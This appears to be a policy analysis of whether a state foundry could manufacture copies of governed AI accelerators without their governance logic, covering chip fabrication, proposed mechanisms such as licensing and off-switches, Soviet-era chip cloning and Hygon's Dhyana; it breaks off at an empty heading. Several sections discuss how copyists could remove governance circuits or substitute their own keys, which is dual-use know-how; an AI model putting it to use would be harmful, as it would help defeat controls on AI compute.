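# Could a State Foundry Make Copies of Advanced AI Chips Without Their Governance Mechanisms?

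## Governed AI chips and how a chip gets made

Proposals for hardware governance of AI would build rules about the use of AI into the chips that run it. Those chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, which are specialised for the matrix arithmetic of training and running AI models. A governed accelerator would have built-in circuits and firmware, called its governance logic, that report on its use or restrict it. For example, it might report its approximate location, count the calculations it performs, or stop working when a licence runs out. Supporters hope that such mechanisms would make export controls enforceable and let rival states check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

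The owner of a governed accelerator can attack the chip directly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts attackers by their resources. A commercial firm trying to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for flaws in the firmware. A state with a semiconductor failure-analysis laboratory can open the package, probe the wiring, and cut or join single connections with a focused ion beam. But it would have to repeat that work on every chip, and a large AI cluster contains tens of thousands. Ansari judges it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit thousands of chips one at a time, and considers supply-chain attacks a more serious threat because one change at the design, packaging or foundry stage affects an entire production run.

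Ansari has in mind a backdoor that someone inserts into a run of chips. A state with its own foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs) might instead obtain the design of a governed accelerator, leave out the governance logic and manufacture the rest. The whole run would then lack that logic, with no laboratory work on individual chips. How realistic this is depends on how chips get made and how much of the work a copied design would save.

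### Inside the package

The accelerator a data centre buys is several pieces of silicon in a single package. In the H100, the processor die is a rectangle of silicon with 80 billion transistors. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it. Each stack consists of memory dies connected by vertical wires, and is close enough to the processor for data to cross thousands of short connections at once. Without HBM, the arithmetic units would spend much of their time waiting for data. The processor and memory are mounted on an interposer, a thin slab (of silicon, in the H100) that carries the fine wiring between them. The interposer is attached to a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that brings in power and spreads the connections far enough apart to connect to an ordinary circuit board. Engineers call the techniques for joining these parts advanced packaging. Newer designs depend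 on it more, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which put two processor dies side by side and let software treat them as one.

No single company makes every part of an advanced AI chip. Nvidia designs the processor but has no chip factories, or fabs. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the processor die and does much of the packaging, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A foundry that copied the die perfectly would still need the HBM and the packaging.

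### From code to silicon

Engineers begin designing a chip by writing its logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, a human-readable description of what each part of the circuit does in each clock cycle. They usually license ready-made designs for some blocks, such as memory interfaces, from outside suppliers.

As the RTL is written, engineers verify it by simulating it, running it on racks of programmable chips that imitate the finished product, and using mathematical tools to prove that particular blocks behave as intended. On a big chip, verification commonly takes at least as much labour as writing the code, because mistakes in silicon are much harder to fix than mistakes in software.

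Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of the chip's gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of small, ready-drawn circuits, and each library is made for one foundry's process. The design therefore starts to become specific to a foundry well before manufacturing begins.

The next step is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Software places the gates and routes the wires between them through a dozen or more levels of metal, while engineers work to meet the requirements for timing, heat and power. The layout must follow the foundry's process design kit (PDK), a set of rules and models that covers, for example, how close two wires may run and how fast a transistor switches when hot. A layout that follows TSMC's PDK will generally break another foundry's rules.

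When the layout passes its checks, the design company releases it for manufacture, a step called tape-out. Everything produced up to this point is data, which a thief could in principle steal on a disk.

A mask shop turns the data into a set of masks, the patterned plates that the foundry uses to print each layer. A leading-edge chip needs several dozen masks. The foundry then builds the chips on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a mask's pattern onto it, and etches or deposits material where the pattern allows. It repeats this for each layer, making the transistors first and then the wiring. The process takes many hundreds of steps, and a wafer typically spends months in the fab.

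Testers then touch each die with fine probes to see which ones work. The share that works well enough to sell or use is the yield. Around this stage the manufacturer can also blow tiny fuses in individual chips to write data into them, such as a unique serial number or cryptographic key. The good dies go on to packaging, where they are joined with memory, and the finished part is tested again.

The first chips back from the foundry rarely work perfectly. Engineers spend months validating them with real firmware and workloads. If they find an error that firmware cannot work around, the company pays for a respin, which is another tape-out with corrected masks.

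Governance logic would enter this flow at several stages, with its circuits in the RTL, its keys at the fuses, and its rules in firmware. Anyone who wants a modified design without it has to decide at which stage to remove it.

### Process nodes and who has them

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, with a name such as "7nm" or "5nm". The names once matched a real dimension of the transistor but are now only a convention. On TSMC's 7nm process, for example, the most closely spaced wires are about 40 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. A smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation, which is why AI accelerators are made on nodes close to the newest. The H100 uses a 5nm-class TSMC process.

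Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. According to Ansari, as of 2023 TSMC dominated manufacturing below 7nm, Samsung and Intel were the only other companies doing it, and fewer than two dozen facilities in the world made chips below 14nm. All three companies have since started production on 2nm-class processes. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, trails them, largely because export controls deny it extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print finer features in one exposure than older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

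Hardware governance depends on this concentration. If a few firms in friendly countries make nearly every frontier chip, their governments can require a governance mechanism in nearly all of them. Ansari regards this opportunity as shrinking, though the works Ansari reviews disagree about how fast. One puts Chinese manufacturing generations behind in key segments, while another documents Chinese chips that nearly match recent Western designs.

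### The mechanisms and how ready they are

Location verification is the governance mechanism furthest along in development. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* seconds means the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres, and using several servers narrows the area. An owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the obvious remaining way to fake a location is to extract the chip's secret key and reply from somewhere else. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

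Licensing goes further, because it can stop a chip from working. A co-processor holds a certificate that an authority signs and must periodically renew. If the certificate lapses, the chip slows down or halts. In one scheme from the research organisation RAND, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its performance. Intel On Demand is a similar commercial system that unlocks processor features for a fee.

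Metering means counting the arithmetic a chip has done, so that a regulator could enforce a limit on a training run. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power. But its makers added them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering a chip whose owner is hostile.

The most detailed off-switch design, proposed by James Petrie, combines metering with licensing. Thousands of tiny security blocks would be scattered across the die, each controlling logic that the chip cannot work without. Each block holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works and is topped up by a new licence. When the allowance reaches zero, the block cuts off its logic and the chip fails. The blocks seem to add little to the chip, since 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors make 400 million, or half of one per cent of the transistors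 in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add protection against attackers who read secrets from the power draw or disrupt the circuit with voltage spikes.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general design called flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the accelerator, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor, which could enforce rules and sign statements about the work, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the details. Breaking the enclosure would wipe the secret keys and could blow fuses that disable the accelerator. The guarantee processor might also require a firmware update about every three months and block the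 accelerator until it got one, which would let governments change the rules later.

Petrie and colleagues want the enclosure to withstand attacks by states and its design to be open source so that rival governments can inspect it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also say that the parties would need to secure and monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors. That condition matters here because an enclosure protects only the chip inside it and has no effect on a chip that another factory made without one.

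Ansari rates twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist in production systems or as functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear route to building them. Ansari based the ratings on published accounts rather than hardware tests, and used the more cautious account where they disagreed.

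| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Export controls; physical inspection of data centres and fabs | Currently deployable |
| Registry that follows each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location verification in software | Near-term |
| Location verification in hardware, with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation and licensing on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
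| Remote attestation and licensing that resist a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| On-chip limits on networking between chips | Speculative |
| Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

Any mechanism that would bind a determined state is in the lower half of the table, which is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty soon. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would then take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. The total is five and a half to eight years.

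### What exists in December 2026

Accelerators with strong governance mechanisms, such as a compulsory licence, a tamper-proof meter or an off-switch, are still proposals, so there are none to copy. The H100 has no such mechanism, so a foundry that cloned it today would not avoid any restriction of this kind.

The H100 has some of the groundwork for governance mechanisms. Nvidia fuses cryptographic keys into each chip at manufacture, the chip checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature, and it can produce a signed report of its state. Nvidia built these features to reassure cloud customers who share machines with strangers. Ansari quotes RAND researchers who point out that the features do not protect the chip's workings from physical attack.

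Software for checking chips' locations is starting to come into use. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (younger cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool uses server telemetry and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the tool is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The article also reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

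Congress may soon make something of this sort compulsory. The Chip Security Act is meant to track where exported chips go, and its text disclaims any requirement for kill switches. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic on-site audits, so exporters might be able to comply without changing the chips' circuits. Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, that the tracking requirements were technically doable, at a time when industry was opposing the bill, according to an MIT Technology Review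 report relayed by Newsroom America.

The Act would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the proper chip restrictions were already in place, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). On 3 December Politico reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

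Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the measures, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills, one restricting chip sales and the other restricting chipmaking equipment. The combined package had not appeared as of 4 December, though Bloomberg expected it within days, so the final wording could still differ from the committee's. In the committee's version, the duty applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Washington has no practical way to impose it on a chip that a Chinese foundry makes for a Chinese customer.

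## Exact copies, ports, modified designs and compatible chips

People call a chip a clone whether its maker worked from another firm's layout or read the programming manual and designed everything else from scratch. Only some kinds of cloning would carry an accelerator's governance logic into the new chip.

An exact copy is a chip made from the original's layout, transistor for transistor. It works only if the copyist's manufacturing process behaves almost exactly like the original one. To achieve this even between its own factories, Intel has matched them down to the equipment settings, under a policy called Copy Exactly. An exact copy includes the governance logic, but the copyist would choose what to write into the fuses. If the chip checks licences against a key stored there, the copyist can write in a different key and issue its own licences. If the key is part of the layout, the copy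 will accept licences only from the original licensing authority, which the copyist was trying to avoid.

A port is the same logical design laid out again for a different manufacturing process. In 2015 Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make its A9 phone processor, which required two separate layouts, and TSMC's version was about 9% larger. Huawei faced similar work when it moved its Ascend accelerators from TSMC to SMIC, though it had the advantage of owning the design. Porting alone does not remove governance logic, because the RTL describes those circuits along with the rest of the chip.

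A modified design is a copy or port with the governance logic removed or neutralised. Its maker must understand the original well enough to find that logic, then show that the rest of the chip still works.

A compatible chip is an independently designed chip that runs software written for the original. For example, the designers of Zilog's 1976 Z80 processor had left Intel and wanted to outperform Intel's 8080 while running all of the 8080's software, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame*. Some Chinese firms now similarly aim to make accelerators that run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A compatible chip has no governance logic unless its designers add some, although they might have to deal with software that requires a response from the missing mechanism.

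An indigenous chip is one that a state's own firms design for the manufacturing processes they can use. It can also be a compatible chip if the designers decide that running foreign software is worth the constraints compatibility puts on the design.

| Type | What the maker needs | Work that remains | What the chip inherits | Governance logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Complete layout and a matching process | Masks, process tuning, testing, packaging | Speed, power use, bugs and software | Present, perhaps with new keys |
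| Port | RTL or netlist, plus the new foundry's PDK and cell library | New layout, replacements for process-specific blocks, verification, then all the work of an exact copy | Software and logic bugs, but not speed or power use | Present |
| Modified design | The design in a form that engineers can understand and edit | Finding and removing the logic and verifying the result, on top of the work of a copy or port | Everything except the changed functions | Absent, if the engineers found all of it |
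| Compatible chip | Documentation of the original's instructions and interfaces, and a full design team | The whole design and manufacturing process | Software | Absent |
| Indigenous chip | A full design team | The whole process, and often new software too | Nothing, unless it is also compatible | Absent |

### Copying in the Soviet bloc

The longest record of states copying foreign chips comes from the Soviet Union and East Germany. According to the website *The Fab visualizations*, engineers in Kiev began copying the Intel 8080, a processor with about 5,000 transistors, in August 1976, two years after its release. They had prototypes in 1977 and 1978, and several Soviet plants eventually made the chip. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) dates the Soviet copy, the K580, to 1978, four years after Intel's original.

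By then, the CIA analysts had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor and thought most were modeled on American chips. But they found that Soviet engineers had adapted the American designs to Soviet fabrication processes instead of copying them exactly, so most of these copies were ports. Even when a chip had only a few thousand transistors, each big enough to see under an ordinary microscope, the designers had to redraw it for the factory that would make it.

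East Germany's best-known copy was the U880, a version of the Z80. A state-owned plant in Erfurt began producing it in 1980, four years after the original went on sale. The U880 reproduced the Z80's undocumented instructions and nearly all of its bugs, which suggests the engineers followed the original circuit closely. But the two chips were not identical. The University of Magdeburg's *U880* (2022) describes the East German chip as an "optimised" clone. One small difference is that the U880 does not set a particular status flag that the Z80 sets after an output instruction called OUTI.

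That difference later helped to identify the origin of another chip. The CPU Shack's *The Story of the Soviet Z80 Processor* points out that Z80-type processors with Soviet markings have exactly the same deviations as the U880. Soviet successor firms bought bare dies from Erfurt and packaged them. Close copying preserves even details that nobody chose to keep, so someone who closely copied a governed accelerator would also reproduce any governance circuits they had failed to recognise.

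Zilog's designers had tried to exploit this by putting "traps" in the Z80 to catch Japanese firms, which they knew made unauthorised copies of American chips. A trap was a transistor that looked normal under a microscope but had different doping (the impurities that set how silicon conducts), so a copyist who drew what they saw would get a faulty chip. Skorobogatov (2014), in *Searching traps in Zilog Z80 CPU*, stripped a Z80 down to its transistors, used an etch that makes differences in doping visible, and found that four of five suspected traps were real. According to Lee (2024), in *The CPU That Will Never Die*, the traps slowed the Japanese firm NEC down but did not stop it. NEC had started early, when one of its employees bought two chips as one of Zilog's first customers.

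Soviet-bloc engineers also copied whole computers. The Soviet SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers imitated Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC's) PDP-11 line and could run DEC's software unchanged, so their users got a large library of programs for free. The SM-1 and SM-2 followed a Hewlett-Packard design but could not run Hewlett-Packard's software. The CIA regarded them as unusual, and it is hard to see what their makers gained from copying a design that couldn't run the original's software.

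DEC's next line, the VAX, led to copies of two types. The first Soviet VAX processor on chips, the 1839 series, imitated the VAX-11/750. DEC had built that machine's processor from many smaller chips on several circuit boards, so the Soviet designers had no single processor chip to photograph and had to reproduce the processor's behaviour in a new design. That makes the 1839 a compatible chip.

East Germany's Erfurt plant reverse-engineered DEC's single-chip MicroVAX 78032 and made a copy, the U80701, in 1989 and 1990. The IT History Society dates the original's introduction to 1985, and the Computer History Museum's *DEC* poster lists it at 101,000 transistors. *MicroVAX 78032* describes the two chips as identical. The U80701 went into a copy of DEC's MicroVAX II computer that reached serial production in 1990, the year East Germany ceased to exist.

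An unnamed government agency told DEC's engineers that the Soviet military was using a diverted VAX to run a missile complex, according to the Computer History Museum's *VAX Russian clone documents*. In that case the military had preferred a smuggled original to a copy. The engineers put a message in Cyrillic on their next VAX chip, in the strip of silicon where a saw separates one die from another. Bitsavers' *CVAX (1987)* translates it as "VAX: When you care enough to steal the very best".

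### How far behind the copies were

Most copies appeared four to seven years after the originals.

| Original | Approximate transistors | Copy | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 8080 (1974) | 5,000 | Soviet K580 (1978) | 4 |
| Zilog Z80 (1976) | 8,500 | East German U880 (1980) | 4 |
| Intel 8086 (1978) | 29,000 | Soviet K1810 (1983) | 5 |
| DEC MicroVAX 78032 (1985) | 101,000 | East German U80701 (1989–90) | 4–5 |
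| Intel 80286 (1982) | 134,000 | East German U80601 (1989) | 7 |

The lag tended to grow with complexity, but not smoothly. The MicroVAX copy took hardly longer than the Z80 copy, despite having about twelve times as many transistors. Some of the lag also came from starting late, since copyists usually wait to see which chips succeed. The Kiev team started two years after Intel released the 8080, which accounts for about half of its four-year lag.

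The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) estimated that, after starting work, the Soviet Union needed at minimum more than three years to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production. A country that relied on copying would therefore stay at least that far behind. The paper also noted that the Soviet Union had taken longer to copy IBM's System/360 family of mainframe computers than IBM had taken to develop it.

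Dates of first production also make the copies look better than they were. Soviet microprocessors seldom came close to the performance of the American originals, and the factories made far fewer of them. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times lower, which would mean about 60,000 to 600,000 chips. Soviet planners hoped to make 1,000 SM minicomputers a year by 1982, while DEC already had almost 100,000 PDP-11s installed around the world.

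Low output was partly self-perpetuating. American manufacturers attributed much of their high yield to their large volumes, because high-volume production quickly shows which process steps cause the most failures. A factory that makes few chips gets less of this information, so its yield improves slowly and its output of good chips stays low. By 1987 the CIA was citing an estimate that the Soviet industry could have made more than ten times as much in the same floor space with American processes and equipment.

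Even buying a complete factory did not always help. In 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an older kind of computer memory, with documentation detailed enough to build duplicates. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The shortfall came from the poor quality of Soviet metals, and the Japanese equipment was apparently fine.

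It is uncertain how much of this would apply to another country, because the Soviet Union was already behind before it began copying chips. An earlier CIA report estimated that in 1970, before the USSR began serial production of computers with integrated circuits, it made about 800 computers and the United States made about 16,000. Many of the causes the agency listed in 1985 were features of the planned economy. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to care about quality, ministries hid information from each other, and design institutes sometimes designed computers that the factory could not build without a redesign. A commercial foundry such as SMIC publishes design rules for its paying customers, so it should avoid at least the last of these problems.

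In one respect, though, the Soviet Union had an easier task than a state that wanted to copy AI chips. Its weapons programmes needed few processors and often used new chips that were still in prototype production, so making a few thousand good chips could be a success. A few thousand AI accelerators would make one fairly small training cluster.

### From thousands of transistors to billions

Copying worked in the 1970s largely because a chip's design was visible on its surface. *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (2024) explains that engineers laid out early processors by hand. These chips had a single layer of metal wiring on top. When Skorobogatov removed that layer from a Z80-type chip, the wiring left an imprint in the glass underneath, and one image was enough to trace every connection.

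Manufacturing the chip was also feasible. A processor of that generation took fewer than ten masks, and its features were several thousand nanometres wide. A factory whose process differed somewhat from Intel's could still make a working chip by redrawing the transistors slightly larger or adjusting the doping. The Soviet industry relied heavily on Western machines and could get much of the necessary equipment. The finished die needed only a simple 40-pin package.

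Copying chips was becoming harder by the mid-1980s. Intel's 386, released in 1985, had 275,000 transistors and a second layer of metal, and software had laid out part of its logic using standard cells. In the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), outside experts concluded that dense chips were so difficult to reverse-engineer that a crash programme to "acquire and copy" was of limited value. They thought even a successful follower would probably remain at least one generation behind.

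The H100 has about nine million times as many transistors as the Z80. A person tracing one transistor a minute without stopping would need six days for the Z80 and about 152,000 years for the H100. In practice, software can recognise a standard cell and find every other place where it appears. Accelerators are also unusually repetitive. The H100's die contains 144 copies of its main computing block, so reverse-engineering one would reveal much of the design. But each block still has hundreds of millions of transistors, under many layers of wiring too fine for any optical microscope to resolve.

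A thief might avoid that work by stealing the design files. Soviet engineers worked from a finished chip without those files, so in this respect the historical comparison overstates how hard copying would be.

It is too optimistic about manufacturing, which is the more serious problem. A foundry can no longer make up for a different process with small adjustments to the drawing, and one without EUV cannot print some of the H100's layers the way TSMC does. The copyist would also need high-bandwidth memory. A state in China's position therefore could not realistically make an exact copy of the H100. It would have to port the design, as the Soviets did for most of their "copies", but the H100 has millions of times as many transistors as those chips did.

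### Hygon's Dhyana

In one modern case, a Chinese company changed a complex American processor, though with permission. In 2016 the American firm AMD licensed its first-generation Zen design to Chinese partners through a series of joint ventures. China wanted a home-grown processor that could run software for x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers, and AMD needed cash (Cutress and Wilson, 2020, *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*). AMD received $293 million plus royalties, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Dhyana*. The Chinese company Hygon sold the resulting family of processors under the name Dhyana.

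The easiest changes to document were in cryptography. AMD's server chips have a feature called Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts each virtual machine's memory so that other software on the same server cannot read it. AMD's version uses widely adopted international algorithms, with RSA, ECDSA and ECDH for keys and signatures, SHA for hashing and AES for encryption. Hygon's version uses the Chinese standards SM2, SM3 and SM4, according to AnandTech's *Hygon CPUs*. SM2 is a public-key system based on elliptic curves, SM3 is a hash function similar to SHA-256, and SM4 is a cipher similar to AES-128. Programmers had to add commands to Linux to support the Chinese standards. Otherwise, Hygon's chips looked much like AMD's Epyc server processors.

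Dhyana fits the definition of a modified design, except that the part changed was cryptography rather than governance logic. In one way it is encouraging for a would-be copyist, because Hygon's engineers replaced the algorithms at the centre of SEV and still had a working processor that ran existing software. Each Zen server die has 4.8 billion transistors, and SEV depends on keys, firmware and a security processor, which a governance mechanism would probably use too.

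But they had help that a thief would lack. Tom's Hardware's *China Finds Zen* reports that AMD said it did not sell its final chip designs to the Chinese partners and instead let them design their own processors from its technology. So they had a design that AMD meant them to edit, and could presumably ask AMD for help. They also replaced each algorithm with another that did the same job, and SEV is an optional feature that a server can run without. The designers of an off-switch, by contrast, would try to make it as hard as possible to separate from the rest of the chip.

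Hygon also didn't have to solve the manufacturing problem, because GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, made Dhyana on the same 14nm process that AMD used for its first-generation Zen chips. So Dhyana is evidence that a Chinese firm could modify a design with billions of transistors, but not that a Chinese foundry could port such a design to its own process.

### Copying as training

A copy that arrives five years late may still be worth making if the engineers learn enough from it to design the next chip themselves. AMD began as a "second source" for Intel, making Intel's chips under licence so that customers did not have to depend on one supplier. It later became Intel's main rival with its own designs, including Zen, which it licensed to China. NEC copied the Z80 and then designed its own processors, which ran software written for Intel's chips. Toshiba built Z80 clones into larger custom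 chips for home computers, as Lee describes. In Erfurt, a successor of the plant that made the U880 is now part of X-Fab, a commercial foundry, so the manufacturing skills there survived the end of East Germany.

Many Soviet officials feared that following the West would cause their own research and development to atrophy, according to the CIA's 1987 conference report. Soviet designers did keep some ability to work independently. An American firm that examined a Soviet K587 processor in 1978 found evidence of original design. But the Soviet industry kept copying for more than a decade afterward and never produced a competitor to Intel.

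The difference probably had more to do with incentives than with copying. AMD and NEC could make money by improving on what they had copied, and would lose customers if they didn't. A Soviet factory that met its quota had little to gain from making a better chip. Chinese chip firms are closer to AMD's position, since they compete with each other for customers who would often prefer to buy from Nvidia.

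Hygon has already partly done this. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed in 2019 that the company would not license more x86 technology to Chinese firms, which left Hygon with a design from 2017 and no successor to copy. Hygon has since released several more generations of server processors. Its engineers developed them without a new licence, though they still build on what Hygon learned from AMD's Zen design.

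## What a stolen or reverse-engineered design contains and lacks

A state that copied a governed accelerator without permission would start with less than AMD gave Hygon. It might have images of a chip it had bought, a netlist its engineers had worked out from such images, a stolen layout, or stolen RTL code. The amount of work left depends mainly on how early in the design process the material comes from, because each step from RTL to silicon loses information. This includes information about why each circuit exists, which a factory doesn't need to make the chip but an engineer needs to change the circuit.

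### Images of a bought chip

Imaging can in principle show every transistor and wire on a chip. *ZTEE*, a Flashbots article about checking chips for sabotage, says the most thorough methods destroy the chip but can reveal even differences in doping, which Zilog used for its traps. Losing a few chips would matter little to a state that could buy more.

Reverse engineering is much harder at advanced nodes. Flashbots points out that the limited precision of imaging matters more as features shrink, and that the closest wires on a 2nm-class process are only about 20 nanometres apart. In 2024, researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used X-rays to map part of a 7nm processor at a resolution of about 4 nanometres, fine enough to follow the wires. But their sample was only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and the H100's die is tens of millions of times larger in area. Commercial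 teardown firms usually study selected parts of a chip, and no one appears to have published a complete reconstruction of a modern accelerator.

Even very accurate imaging would leave many errors. If software misread one transistor in a million, its reconstruction of the H100 would contain 80,000 mistakes. Engineers could find some of them by comparing the 144 copies of the main computing block and rejecting any reading that appeared in only one. For parts that appear once, such as a security processor, they could compare images of several chips. That would catch random errors, but not places where every image was ambiguous in the same way.

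The design does not include the chips' secret keys. Imaging might reveal a key stored in fuses, since blown fuses are fairly large, but that key would belong only to the chip that was imaged. Some chips derive their key from tiny random variations in manufacturing, so even a perfect copy would have a different key. A copyist therefore couldn't easily pass off a batch of copies as chips that a regulator had registered.

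### A recovered netlist

Software can turn good images into a netlist by recognising each gate and tracing its connections. The netlist describes everything the digital logic does, and engineers can simulate it, but it is very hard to read. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes one line of RTL, and the names usually make clear what the numbers are for. In a recovered netlist, it takes a few hundred gates joined by wires with arbitrary labels. The netlist also lacks the original hierarchy of named blocks within blocks. Engineers have to work out which gates form the adder, and then whether it is adding up a matrix product or a usage allowance.

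The netlist also lacks timing constraints, which specify how fast each clock runs and which signals may take longer than one clock cycle. Without them, layout software would try to get every signal to its destination within one cycle, even those the designers had allowed several. It might fail, or waste space and power on signals that didn't need to be fast.

The copyist would also have to write new test benches, the programs that feed inputs to a simulated design and check its outputs. This could be one of the largest costs of the project. Unlike the original designers, the copyist would have the advantage of a working chip to compare results with, but the comparison would only cover inputs that somebody thought to try.

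A netlist can still be the basis for a port to another foundry's process, because design software can swap each gate for an equivalent from that foundry's library. But the original designers decided how much work to fit into each clock cycle based on the speed of the original process. On a slower process, the copyist would have to slow the clock or move logic between cycles in a netlist that nobody fully understood.

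### A stolen layout

A layout contains the exact shape of everything on the die, including the parts that are hardest to recreate. These include analogue blocks, which work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros. They generate the clock signals, for example, and drive data to the HBM at high speed. The layout also contains the memory macros, which are dense arrays of on-chip memory, and any blocks the designer licensed from other companies. A layout is almost ready for mask-making at the foundry it was drawn for.

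A chip layout is nearly useless as a drawing at a foundry with different design rules, because every gate has the wrong shape for the new factory. Enlarging the whole drawing doesn't solve this, because different parts need to grow by different amounts. The closest wires are about 28 nanometres apart on TSMC's 5nm process and about 40 on its 7nm process, so a 5nm layout would need about 40% more room between wires but only about 10% more between transistor gates. Enlarging everything by 40% in each direction would also roughly double the chip's area, and the H100's die, at 814 square millimetres, is already close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

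The copyist would do better to extract a netlist from the layout. Software can read the gates and connections from the layout file without imaging errors, and the file often preserves the names of the standard cells and some larger blocks. The copyist would still lack the timing constraints and test benches.

Layouts may be easier to steal than RTL because more companies have them. The foundry and the mask shop need the layout but not the RTL. Designers who worry about theft at the foundry can use logic locking, which adds gates that stop the chip from working properly until someone loads a secret key. A thief who took only the layout wouldn't have that key.

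### Stolen RTL and its supporting files

RTL is the most useful starting point for a port because it describes what the circuits should do, mostly without reference to any manufacturing process. Engineers can synthesize it with the new foundry's cell library to produce a new netlist and layout. If the new process is slower, they can spread a long calculation over two clock cycles. If its transistors are bigger, they can reduce the number of computing blocks, sometimes by changing a few parameters. They can also read the code to find out what each block is for.

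Even a complete set of RTL, timing constraints, test benches and scripts would have gaps. Suppliers of licensed blocks, which include Cadence, Synopsys and Rambus according to Flashbots, may deliver a block as encrypted code or as a finished layout for one process, so the copyist might find only a list of its inputs and outputs. RTL also usually represents analogue blocks and memory macros with simplified models that work for simulation but contain no circuit to manufacture. The copyist would have to design replacements for its own foundry or license them. It would also need design software, which costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year.

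The table assumes that the copyist has the whole chip in each case.

| | Images | Recovered netlist | Stolen layout | Stolen RTL and supporting files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and hierarchy | None | None until engineers work them out | Some cell and block names | Complete |
| Timing constraints | None | None | None | Complete |
| Test benches | None | None | None | Complete |
| Analogue blocks | Approximate shapes | Circuit diagram at best | Exact shapes for the original process | Simplified models |
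| Memory macros | Approximate shapes | Sizes and connections | Exact shapes for the original process | Sizes and connections |
| Licensed blocks | Approximate shapes | Unexplained gates | Exact shapes for the original process | Often encrypted or missing |
| Factory test programs | None | None, but software can generate some | None, but software can generate some | Sometimes included |

### Firmware, compilers and factory tests

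Anyone who buys an Nvidia accelerator can get its firmware and compilers, but mostly without the source code. A sufficiently close copy of the chip could use this software unchanged. If porting the chip design altered something the firmware controls, such as the memory interface, the copyist would need different firmware. The copyist could build its own key into the chip to pass the firmware signature check, but rewriting the firmware without the source code would take more work.

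Factory test programs specify the signals a tester sends into each die and the responses it should return. Software can generate many of the tests for digital logic from a netlist, but memory and analogue blocks need separate tests, and a new manufacturing process will have different common defects. The tests also affect how many chips the factory can use. Nvidia enables at most 132 of the H100's 144 computing blocks, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still be sold. A copyist who couldn't identify the faulty blocks and switch them off would have to discard many of those dies.

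### The AMD and Nvidia thefts

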